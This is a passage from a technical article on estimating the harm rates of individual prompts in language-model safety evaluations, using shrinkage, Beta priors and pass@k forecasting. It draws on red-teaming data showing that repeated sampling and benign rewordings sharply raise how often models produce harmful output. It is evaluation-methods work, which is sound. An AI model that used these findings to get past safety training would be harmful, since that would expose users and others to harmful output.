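Chen found the same kind of failure, with the link reversed, in estimates of economic mobility (how children from low-income families fare as adults) for thousands of US neighbourhoods. Estimates for Black children are noisy in neighbourhoods with few low-income Black families, but these children tend to do better there. Standard shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates towards an overall average that is too low for them.

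Chen compared methods on simulated data modelled on 15 mobility measures, and calculated the share of the possible reduction in squared error that each method achieved. Without adjustment for neighbourhood characteristics, the median share was 30% for a normal prior, 51% for nonparametric maximum likelihood and 87% for Chen's method. On one measure, the normal prior did much worse than the raw estimates because its precision weights produced a bad shrinkage target. With the adjustment, the normal prior's median rose to 70%, and Chen's method exceeded 90% on every measure. The result is more convincing because the simulation didn't assume that the prior has the same shape at every level of precision.

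The link also affects decisions. Chen used each method to choose the top third of neighbourhoods in 20 large urban areas and checked the choices against held-out data. For the median measure, switching from standard shrinkage to Chen's method improved the choices 3.2 times as much as switching from raw estimates to standard shrinkage.

### Sampling suspicious prompts more often

A safety evaluator may create the same link on purpose by drawing more completions for prompts that look dangerous. Suppose 900 ordinary prompts have a 1% harm rate and get five completions each, while 100 suspicious prompts have a 30% rate and get 50 each. The average harm rate is 3.9% across prompts but 16.3% across completions, because more than half of the completions come from the suspicious prompts. Shrinking towards 16.3% will greatly overestimate the ordinary prompts' harm rates.

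Even an evaluator who knows the exact distribution of harm rates over all 1,000 prompts can get bad estimates by using it as the prior and ignoring how the prompts got their K. An ordinary prompt with one harmful completion out of five then gets an estimate of 14%, although every prompt with K = 5 has a rate of 1%, so the evaluator could have determined the correct rate from K alone. About 43 of the ordinary prompts will have exactly one harmful completion. This example assumes that the evaluator sets K in advance, from a prompt's topic or an earlier test. A stopping rule that reacts to the outcomes can also bias the raw rates.

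The remedy from the baseball and neighbourhood data also applies here if K replaces the standard error. The evaluator can fit one Beta prior to the prompts with five completions and another to those with 50, which is a binomial counterpart of the group-linear method. If K takes many values, the evaluator can let a and b vary smoothly with K, as the prior varies with the standard error in Chen's method. If the reason for the extra sampling, such as the prompt's topic, was recorded, the evaluator can also use it as a predictor.

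Using estimated standard errors directly would fail, because they depend on the labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and five completions each, the 50 prompts with one harmful completion and the eight with four all have the same estimated standard error. Their average raw rate is 28%. Chen's first step would therefore pull a prompt with one harmful completion up from 20% towards 28%, even though the average over all prompts is 4%. Prompts with no harmful completions have an estimated standard error of zero, a case Chen's theorems don't cover.

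The arcsine transformation doesn't make the normal methods suitable for low harm rates either. Brown recommends it for players with more than ten at-bats, and its variance formula works reasonably well for true rates above about 15%. For a prompt with a 1% harm rate and five completions, the formula gives a noise variance of 0.05, but the actual variance is about 0.004. If none of the five completions is harmful, converting the transformed value back to a rate gives 4.5%, even before shrinkage. Using the binomial distribution directly is safer for harm labels.

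Splitting prompts by K can increase error, because each group's prior must be estimated from that group alone. With only 81 pitchers and no link between at-bats and ability, the group-linear method had almost twice the error of SURE. Held-out regression needs the same K for every prompt, so the evaluator would have to run it separately in each group. That is reasonable for the 900 ordinary prompts. The 100 suspicious prompts are too few to estimate a separate value for each possible count out of 50, but they also need less shrinkage because their raw rates are less noisy. At a 30% harm rate, the raw rate has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points with 50 completions, compared with 20 points with five.

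## Large-sample measurements of how harm rates vary across prompts

How much pooling can help depends on how harm rates are actually distributed across prompts. Five completions per prompt reveal little about that distribution, but a few research groups have sampled the same prompts hundreds or thousands of times. Their data mostly show that a few prompts produce harm often, while many more have rates too low for an ordinary evaluation to detect.

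### Ten thousand completions per prompt

Angell and colleagues have made the most thorough measurements so far, with 10,000 completions per request. They used 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of which tried to get around the models' safety training. The table gives, for each of the five models, the share of requests that led to at least one harmful completion. The figures for 100 completions come from a separate check of three of the models on 100 of the requests.

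| Model | One top-scoring completion | 100 random completions | 10,000 random completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | – | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | – | 17.9% |

These shares limit how many prompts can have high harm rates, without any assumption about the prior. A prompt with a 1% harm rate has a 63% chance of producing harm at least once in 100 completions. Only 11% of prompts did so with Llama-3.1-8B, which means at most about 17% (0.11/0.63) can have harm rates above 1% for that model. The same calculation gives at most 27% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Phi-4.

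A prompt with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of producing harm within 10,000 completions, so at least 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's prompts must have higher rates. Together with the previous limit, this means that roughly half or more of its prompts have harm rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The limits are approximate because the 100-prompt check has a standard error of about three percentage points.

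Llama-3.1-8B produced harm on fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first but on more after about 1,000 completions per prompt. It seems to have fewer prompts with harm rates near 1% and more with rates near 0.01%, so which model looks safer depends on how often people will send each prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar reversal between two kinds of adversarial attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. The kind that succeeded on fewer prompts at the first attempt had succeeded on more by the fifteenth.

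At such low rates, some of the harmful labels could be mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1 completion in 10,000 would flag 63% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 10,000 completions. But only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's prompts showed any harm, so if false alarms are equally likely on every completion, the judge can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 50,000. Mistakes at that rate would account for no more than 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. The argument is weaker if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

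### Importance sampling

Even 10,000 completions give only a rough estimate of a low rate. If ten of them are harmful, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Importance sampling can estimate a single prompt's low rate of harm from fewer samples, without using the other prompts. The evaluator samples from a version of the model modified to produce harmful completions more often. Each completion is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, so a harmful completion that the modification made 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth of a harmful completion. The weighted average has the right expected value if the modified model can produce everything the original can, but it is precise only if the modified model also tends to produce the same kinds of harm. Angell and colleagues matched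 their 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

Where the weights are available, an evaluator could use this method on some of the zero-count prompts, which pooling can't tell apart.

### Rewording the same request

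A harm rate belongs to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimated the harm rate of every version by importance sampling. Many of the rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, these were the estimates for the original and for its most harmful rewording:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
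| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Angell and colleagues also checked the worst rewordings by ordinary sampling, which matters because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. With 100 completions per prompt, the share of requests that produced harm rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is clearly real, but these increases are for the worst wording, not a typical one.

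An evaluator who draws one completion for each of five rewordings of a prompt is estimating the average harm rate across wordings, which may be very different from the rate for any one wording. That average may be more useful, since users phrase the same request in many ways. But estimating it requires a separate prior, because averaging over wordings changes the histogram of harm rates.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest harm rate among prompts from the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This shows that a histogram of harm rates from one random sample of prompts also applies to another sample from the same collection. It was a fairly easy test, though, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both parts.

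### The pile-up near zero

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the shape of the histogram near zero from how success grows with repeated attempts. It uses data that Hughes and colleagues collected in 2024 on adversarial attempts against commercial models, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests.

For a single prompt with rate p, the chance of no success in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Across all the prompts together, the share with no success fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, k^(−b). (Strictly, Schaeffer and colleagues fit the negative logarithm of the share with at least one success, which is almost the same number once most prompts have had a success.)

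Prompts with very low rates explain the difference. Suppose the density of harm rates near zero is C × p^(b − 1), where C is a constant. For small p, a prompt's chance of producing no harmful output in k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−pk). Averaging this over the density gives C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. Each prompt's chance falls exponentially with k, but the average falls only as a power law because enough prompts have very low rates. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the number of attempts requires this density near zero.

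Their fitted values of b range from 0.26 to 0.49, which means that the density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. With b = 0.3, about half of the prompts with rates below 1% also have rates below 0.1%, and half of those are below 0.01%. The fitted curves can also be evaluated at the numbers of completions that ordinary evaluations use:

| Model | b | No success in 5 attempts | In 20 | In 10,000 |
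| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.26 | 98% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.30 | 98% | 92% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.31 | 88% | 74% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 85% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 81% | 57% | 4% |
| Claude Opus | 0.45 | 72% | 50% | 4% |

These values come from a fitted curve rather than direct counts, and they describe models from 2024. The attempts on each request used different versions of the prompt, so each rate is an average over versions. Because the attempts on each request stopped after the first success, the data are of little use for estimating the exact rates of the most vulnerable prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction, but suspect that it explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less well here than on mathematics problems, where every problem had 10,000 attempts.

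Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so success rates did not pile up near zero, and the share of requests without a success fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the pile-up arises partly because people build benchmarks to span a range of difficulty. I would therefore not reuse a value of b from one prompt set on another.

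### Which curve describes the histogram

Near zero, the density of a Beta distribution with a below 1 follows a power law with exponent a − 1, which corresponds to b − 1 in the power-law description. The two descriptions therefore match at the lowest rates and can differ only in the rest of the histogram. For adversarial attempts, Feng and colleagues typically find a below 1 and the Beta's second parameter, also written b, below 2. With a = 0.4 and b = 2 in the Beta distribution, the average rate is 17%.

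Plain requests have far lower harm rates than the adversarial data. A Beta distribution that reproduces Llama-3.1-8B's results on plain requests at both 100 and 10,000 completions has a of about 0.37 and b of about 270, for an average rate of 0.14%. The value of a is similar to those in the adversarial data. Schaeffer and colleagues also found low rates in their own data, where the highest rate was often only 1% or 10%, and they needed an extra parameter for the maximum rate to get a good fit.

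Some data have a second peak at high rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts, with three completions per prompt from each model at temperature 0. The average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures, so the remaining pairs failed in about 79% of their completions on average. If every pair had the same 14.4% rate, only 63% would have had no failures. Temperature 0 exaggerates this pattern because it makes completions more alike, and the failures include incoherent answers as well as harmful ones.

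Broadwater also reports that failure probabilities rise with the number of samples, K. The expected raw rate does not depend on K, so the increase probably reflects the growing share of prompts with at least one failure.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes two peaks in the distribution of harm rates in adversarial data with 100 draws per prompt. Some prompts produced harm on nearly every draw, while a large share never did. A single Beta distribution could not fit this pattern, and the fit was still poor after adding a group of prompts with a harm rate of exactly zero.

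Angell and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that any group of prompts has a harm rate of exactly zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of prompts would have shown no harmful output after 100 completions, but only 26% would after 10,000. With unrestricted sampling, softmax gives every token some probability, so no harm rate is exactly zero. Extra mass at zero can still conveniently approximate rates too low to matter at the planned number of uses, but its size depends on how many completions the evaluator drew.

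A mixture of several Betas can represent two peaks, but a small K provides little information for fitting it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a standard statistical criterion to select the number of Betas, from one to four. With five attempts at each of 3,600 graduate-level science questions, this selected a single Beta for every model. A mixture of two Betas has five parameters, and five attempts per question identify only five moments, so this result is weak evidence that the true histogram has one peak.

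### What an evaluator sees with 5 to 20 completions

Most prompts will have a count of zero. In the plain-request data, 83% to 95% of prompts produced no harmful output in 100 completions, so the zero-count share at K = 5 or K = 20 must be at least as high. The fitted adversarial curves give a zero-count share of 72% to 98% at K = 5 and 50% to 95% at K = 20.

Most of these prompts have harm rates far below 1/K. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives their distribution for problem-solving tasks. If the prior has a power-law tail near zero, the rates of the units that remain unsolved after many attempts approximately follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and K + 1, whatever the prior looks like at higher rates. With a = 0.3 this gives:

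| K | 1/K | Average rate of zero-count prompts | Half of them are below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.35% |

The approximation is rough at K = 5, and the rates for plain requests are even lower. Under the Beta distribution fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with no harmful output in five completions have an estimated average harm rate of 0.13%. Pooling can estimate this average, but the rates of individual prompts range over several orders of magnitude.

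The estimate for a prompt with one harmful completion out of five depends heavily on the few prompts with high rates. Under the Beta fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, such a prompt has a posterior mean of 0.5%. If 1.6% of prompts, the share whose top-scoring completion was harmful, instead had rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the posterior mean would be about 9%. In either case, an evaluation with 313 prompts and five completions each would contain only two or three prompts with exactly one harmful completion, too few for held-out regression or a fitted Beta to determine which estimate is right.

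## Tests of pooled estimates on language models

To test a pooling method, researchers apply it to a few completions per prompt and compare the result with a reference rate from many more completions. Most tests on language models check a single number for the whole prompt set, such as the share of prompts that produce harm at least once in 1,000 tries. A method can get that number right even if its estimates for individual prompts are wrong. For example, with one completion per prompt (K = 1), every raw rate is 0 or 1, but the average of the raw rates is still an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate.

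### Forecasts for a whole set of prompts

The test most like a safety evaluation is by Feng and colleagues, who call their method SABER. They used N = 159 harmful requests with K = 100 completions each, and tried every combination of three kinds of adversarial attempt, two models and two judges, which makes 12 in total. SABER fits a Beta prior to the counts by maximum likelihood and then forecasts how many requests will have produced harm after more tries. The version that usually did best takes only the parameter a from the fit. If a share F of the requests show no harm in K tries, the forecast share with no harm in T tries is

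F × (K/T)^a

For example, if 40% of requests show no harm in 100 tries and a = 0.4, the forecast share showing none in 1,000 tries is 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 16%.

At 1,000 tries, SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline puts each request's raw rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^1000 and averages the results. It is weak because it forecasts almost exactly 100% for a request with one harmful completion in 100, and 0% for a request with none. Its average is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that have already produced harm.

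The average also includes five combinations, out of 12, that were easy to forecast because more than 98% of requests had produced harm by 1,000 tries. Over the other seven, the mean error was 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the baseline. SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, and a safety evaluator would probably prefer forecasts that were too high. Each error is also for the average of five forecasts from independent runs. Single forecasts varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points, so one evaluation would typically be slightly less accurate.

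Feng and colleagues report forecasts for 20 and 50 tries from ten completions per request (K = 10) in two combinations. SABER's errors were between 0.3 and 1.8 points, and the baseline's were between 4.1 and 22.7. These forecasts cover only two to five times as many tries as were sampled, and at least 84% of the requests in each combination produced harm within 20 tries. With plain requests to a well-trained model, ten completions per request would include very few harmful ones to fit.

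Another test used unequal sampling, with each request's K drawn at random between 1 and 100. For GPT-4.1-mini at 200 tries, the mean error was 2.5 points, compared with 13.8 for the baseline. K was unrelated to the harm rate, so the test doesn't cover the harder case in which an evaluator samples suspicious prompts more often. Using fewer requests raised the mean error only slightly, from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

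All of these errors are for the benchmark total. SABER's formula does not estimate the harm rate of individual requests. The fitted Beta distribution could give a posterior mean for each request, but shuffling those means among the requests would not change the forecast total.

### What the assumed prior contributes

Beta-binomial forecasts have also done well against stronger baselines. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) again forecast pass@k, using roughly one to 100 attempts per problem, and compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts at each problem. The tests used three sets of 100 to 200 problems each, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with three to six models per set.

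One competing method fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, then extrapolates. It often predicted success rates above 100%. It treats the data points as independent measurements, although they all come from the same attempts, and it assumes a power law that may hold only for large k. The other competing method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the raw rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. It puts too much weight near zero, and its forecasts for large k were consistently too low. The Beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the reference across models and datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues had added a parameter for the highest possible rate, but Kazdan and colleagues found that it did not improve the predictions.

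However, the new method also took more of its samples from the hardest problems, while its competitors sampled every problem equally often. Kazdan and colleagues say that the separate effect of the sampling is hard to isolate on these datasets. They also show that with unlimited attempts per problem, the fit converges to the best available Beta distribution, whose forecast can still be wrong.

Singh and Singh measured the error in forecasts from a fitted Beta, using the same data as for their bounds on pass@k. They fitted the Beta to the counts expected with K = 64 and unlimited problems, then forecast the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The last column of the table gives their bounds for comparison.

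| Model and problems | Reference | Fitted Beta | Range with no assumed prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics (MATH) | 6.6% | 8.7% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, mathematics (MATH) | 3.0% | 4.3% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming (CodeContests) | 68.1% | 72.3% | 71.3% |

(The first two columns of figures give a small positive success rate to problems with no success in 10,000 attempts, while the range treats those rates as exactly zero. This matters mainly for the programming problems, where the reference would be 71.3% with rates of zero.)

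Although 64 attempts per problem almost determine the answer, the fitted Beta distribution gets it wrong because a curve with two parameters can't match all the detail in the counts. In the school mathematics set, one problem out of 127 had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. The fitted Beta puts almost no weight on rates that low, so its forecast is about 200 times too small.

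In percentage points, though, the Beta's four errors are 2.2, 1.3, 0.2 and 4.2. Their average is 2.0, about as good as SABER's 1.66. The error in the total can therefore be small even when the prior has the wrong shape and the relative error is very large in the part of the distribution that matters.

The approach without an assumed prior looks much less informative with a realistic number of problems. When Singh and Singh simulated evaluations with 140 programming problems and K = 16, the simple interval described earlier for the unsolved share typically ran from nearly zero to 90%. They recommend reporting a Beta forecast next to the range the data allow.

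One possible compromise is a prior that puts extra probability on a rate of exactly zero. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared several empirical Bayes priors on three programming benchmarks. The extra probability at zero was particularly informative in a setting where many tasks had success rates near zero. Many harm rates are also near zero, although they are unlikely to be exactly zero. The paper again estimated the total for each benchmark.

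### Accuracy on each topic

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested empirical Bayes estimates of a model's accuracy on each topic in a benchmark. They knew of no earlier extensive test of the approach for this purpose. The datasets had from 40 to more than 200 topics each. Each topic had different questions rather than K completions of one prompt, and the number of questions varied by topic. The smallest topic with 50 or more questions in the full dataset contributed at least ten.

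Their method first uses a flexible regression to predict each topic's accuracy, from features such as the topic's text and the model's confidence in its answers. It then combines the prediction with the raw accuracy:

(A × raw accuracy + V × prediction) / (A + V)

V is the noise variance of the topic's raw accuracy, and A is the estimated variance of the true accuracies around the predictions. The more data a topic has, the closer its estimate moves from the prediction to its raw accuracy. This is the normal-prior formula described earlier, except that each topic's estimate shrinks towards its own prediction instead of a common average.

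The tests of the combined estimate used four small open models, drew 1,000 random samples from each dataset, and took the accuracy on the full dataset as the reference. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the raw accuracies and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The regression alone tended to have lower error than the raw accuracy with 15 questions or fewer, but often had higher error with more questions. The combined estimate did well in both cases.

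Pooling can also make estimates less accurate. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection, the mean squared error was 0.0010 for the raw accuracies, 0.0016 for the combined estimates and 0.0195 for the regression. Most topics were large, so the raw accuracies were already precise, and even a small pull towards poor predictions made them worse. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the combined estimates reduced the error from 0.0122 to 0.0096.

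The 95% confidence intervals for the combined estimates were 20% narrower on average than those for the raw accuracies. For most datasets, the combined intervals contained the reference value at least 90% of the time, while the raw intervals reached 95%. With normal errors, a 90% interval is 16% narrower than a 95% interval, so where coverage was close to 90%, most of the narrowing came from lower coverage.

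Fogliato and colleagues also removed groups of predictors to see which mattered. The error rose most when they removed the models' confidence scores and the terms for each model's general accuracy. Removing the topic's text made little difference. The regression therefore seems to have worked largely by pulling each topic's estimate towards the model's overall accuracy, much as ordinary shrinkage would. This is weak support for the idea that a prompt's wording could help predict its harm rate.

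With harm labels, the method would also leave every prompt that had no harmful samples at its raw rate of zero, because of the problem with estimated noise variances described earlier.

Most later work has not repeated this kind of test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) puts a Dirichlet prior on each question's outcome probabilities. The Dirichlet extends the Beta to more than two outcomes, so it also covers graded scores. In the paper's experiments on competition mathematics, rankings of models settle with fewer samples than under pass@k, but this is evidence about models, not about single questions. Milletarì and Kundu keep the raw rates for each task and calculate the uncertainty of their average.

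### Success rates of single prompts during training

The closest tests of estimates for single prompts come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. In one common form, the model answers each mathematics problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. The training algorithm measures whether an answer is better than usual for its problem by comparing it with an estimate of how often the current model solves that problem. It makes this estimate for many problems at once, typically with K, the number of answers per problem, between 2 and 16.

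Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, estimate the expected reward for each answer as

(1 − λ) × (average of the problem's other K − 1 rewards) + λ × (average over the other problems)

If the other three rewards for a problem are 1, 0 and 0, the average reward on the other problems is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.37. The formula leaves out the answer's own reward because including it would bias the training, so the estimate is a form of held-out prediction. In effect, it is Coey and Cunningham's regression on the plain mean of the other replicates, with the slope calculated from variances instead of fitted. The theorem behind it does not require the distribution of success rates to have a particular shape. The best λ is approximately the noise variance of the mean of K − 1 rewards divided by the sum of that variance and the between-prompt variance.

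One test used 20 random batches of N = 64 problems at various points in the training of a four-billion-parameter model. The reference value for each problem was its average reward over 128 separate answers. The shrunken estimates had lower squared error than both the unshrunk average of the other rewards and the average over the whole batch at every K tested.

The improvement was measured against the average of only K − 1 rewards, which at K = 2 is a single 0 or 1. An evaluator would use the raw rate from both completions, which has half the error and is more accurate than a single shrunken prediction. As with Aurora, averaging a prompt's K predictions fixes this. The three published reductions fit a population in which the average variance of a reward within a prompt is 1.1 times the between-prompt variance. In that population, averaging the predictions would give reductions of 39%, 24%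 and 13%.

| K | Measured reduction, compared with the average of the other K − 1 rewards | Calculated reduction after averaging, compared with the raw rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39.4% | 33% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 21% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 12% |

The gains could be larger at K = 2. Zeng and colleagues' code estimates the between-prompt variance with the variance of the raw averages, which includes noise. It also calculates the noise variance as if each average contained K rewards, when it contains only K − 1. At K = 2, the resulting λ is about half of what their theorem recommends, and using the recommended λ would raise the 39% to about 53%. At K = 8, the difference is negligible. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) uses a similar estimate but removes the noise from the between-prompt variance.

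*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) combines each prompt's new results with its own earlier results, rather than with results from other prompts. Training goes through the prompts four times, and the model changes between passes. Each prompt has its own Beta distribution, which starts at a = b = 1. On every pass, the method multiplies a and b by a discount factor, then adds the new successes to a and the new failures to b. With a discount of 0.4, a prompt with two successes out of eight on the first pass and five out of eight on the second gets estimates of 0.27 and then 0.52, while its raw rates are 0.25 and 0.63.

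The test covered a random tenth of 17,280 mathematics problems, with K = 8 and 128 extra answers per problem as the reference:

| Method | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Raw rate | about 0.0116 |
| Adding 0.3 imaginary successes and 0.3 failures | 0.0108 |
| Moving average of the problem's raw rates | 0.0086 |
| Discounted Beta | 0.0083 |

The first figure is not published but follows from the second and the error formula for that method. Adding a fixed number of imaginary outcomes barely reduces the error, while using the problem's own history reduces it by more than a quarter. Kim and colleagues also tried a Beta prior fitted to all the problems together, which beat the raw rate but not the discounted Beta at its best setting.

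In that last comparison, the discounted method had up to four times as much data on each problem, and its discount of 0.4 was the value that gave the lowest error in this same test. The shared prior needed no tuning, so the result doesn't show that pooling across prompts is inherently less accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They calculated the errors by putting the reference rates into formulas, not by comparing each estimate with its reference rate. The formulas assume independent answers, so the test can't show whether dependence between answers makes the estimates worse. A safety evaluator could use the discounted method only with earlier counts for the same prompts, for example from a previous version of the model.

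### From training rewards to harm rates

None of these studies tests held-out regression, or any other method without an assumed prior, on the harm rates of single prompts. The result of Zeng and colleagues comes closest, because it covers single prompts with yes/no outcomes and a small K, and assumes no prior. It is good evidence that pooling works on language models under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain would be for harm rates, which are distributed very differently.

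For a Beta prior, the average variance within a prompt divided by the variance between prompts equals a + b. This ratio is 1.1 in their data. The Beta given in the previous section, which reproduces Llama-3.1-8B's results on plain harmful requests, has an a + b of about 270. With K = 5, the best rule keeps 82% of a raw rate's distance from the average when a + b is 1.1, and less than 2% when it is 270.

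In the second case, giving every prompt the same average rate would lower the expected squared error of the raw rates by 98%. The best possible estimate would remove only about 2% of the remaining error. On such prompts, a method that can't distinguish one prompt from another could still show an enormous improvement over the raw rates. A useful test therefore needs the overall average as a second baseline, as Brown's batting data had. It should also measure relative errors, since confusing harm rates of 0.01% and 0.5% produces only a small absolute error.

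Suppose instead that 1.6% of the prompts have harm rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in the earlier example. The between-prompt variance becomes about a thousand times larger, and the best straight-line rule keeps 87% of each raw rate's distance from the average. For a prompt with one harmful completion out of five, it gives an estimate of about 17%, but the correct posterior mean is about 9%. The rule of Zeng and colleagues has the same limitation because it uses almost the same λ for every prompt, whatever its count.

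Held-out regression on the counts can fit a curve instead of a straight line, so it should do better than the methods tested so far on this kind of population. But an evaluation of ordinary size would contain too few prompts with exactly one harmful completion to estimate that curve.

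## Evidence on dependent samples, changing models and judge error

Every method described so far treats a prompt's K completions as independent draws with one fixed harm rate. Shrinkage depends on this assumption more than the raw rate does, because anything that makes a prompt's completions more alike will look like a real difference between prompts.

### When repeated outputs are independent

If the evaluator freezes the model's weights, the settings and the judge, and gives every completion a fresh random seed, a prompt's completions are almost guaranteed to be independent of each other. Milletarì and Kundu show that when an agent's configuration and environment are fixed, the covariance of two attempts at the same task equals the between-task variance.

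Labels from the same prompt are therefore correlated across the prompt set as a whole, as expected. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this as the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.47 in the 1,000-prompt example. The independence assumption is violated only if completions of a single prompt are still correlated when that prompt's harm rate is already known.

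Unequal variance alone breaks nothing. Noisier labels are just as independent of one another, and Aurora's identity never requires equal noise.

Independent samples can also produce a large spread between repeated evaluations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Fully independent attempts would give a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the average variance within a task were 0.11, an unremarkable value.

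The "almost" is needed because rounding depends on the hardware and on the other requests in the batch. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. At temperature 0, with the common 16-bit number format BF16, one model's outputs diverged across these setups for over 90% of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, they diverged for 2.2%.

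Under random sampling, rounding seems to change which completion appears without much changing how likely each kind of completion is. On 30 competition problems, the same model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. A real difference between set-ups would not shrink with more samples. If the average variance within a problem is 0.1, independent sampling alone would give standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.7 points.

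*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the closest measurements for safety labels. It compares the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Across three small models, 0.51% of labels changed, but a manual review of 63 candidate changes found only 17 real ones, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. In a test of 15 models, the share of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the changed cases, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with software that makes rounding independent of batch size.

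Another of Kadadekar's tests varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, which makes it far too insensitive for harm rates near 1%.

### Conditions shared within a run

Suppose the evaluator draws all of a prompt's completions in one run, meaning on the same server, on the same date or in the same session. If conditions during the run raise or lower that prompt's harm rate, its completions are correlated even after we account for its long-run rate. Call this within-run correlation r. The covariance of two replicates then becomes

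between-prompt variance + r × average of p(1 − p)

Held-out regression treats the whole sum as real variation between prompts, so it shrinks too little. The table shows how much of a prompt's distance from the average remains after shrinkage when the method regresses each label on the mean of the other four (K = 5, unlimited prompts). The last column uses the Beta distribution that reproduces Llama-3.1-8B's results on plain requests.

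| r | Every prompt has a 10% harm rate | 1,000-prompt example | Llama-3.1-8B, plain requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 78% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 78% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 81% | 32% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small r hardly matters when prompts' rates differ a lot. But when the rates are nearly alike, as in the last column, the average of p(1 − p) is about 270 times the between-prompt variance, so r = 0.01 more than triples the apparent variance. The resulting estimates are about 5% worse, in squared error, than giving every prompt the same rate.

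However, an r of 0.01 may be unrealistic for such rare harm. For a prompt with a mean harm rate of 0.14%, the rate would have to vary between runs with a standard deviation 2.7 times its mean.

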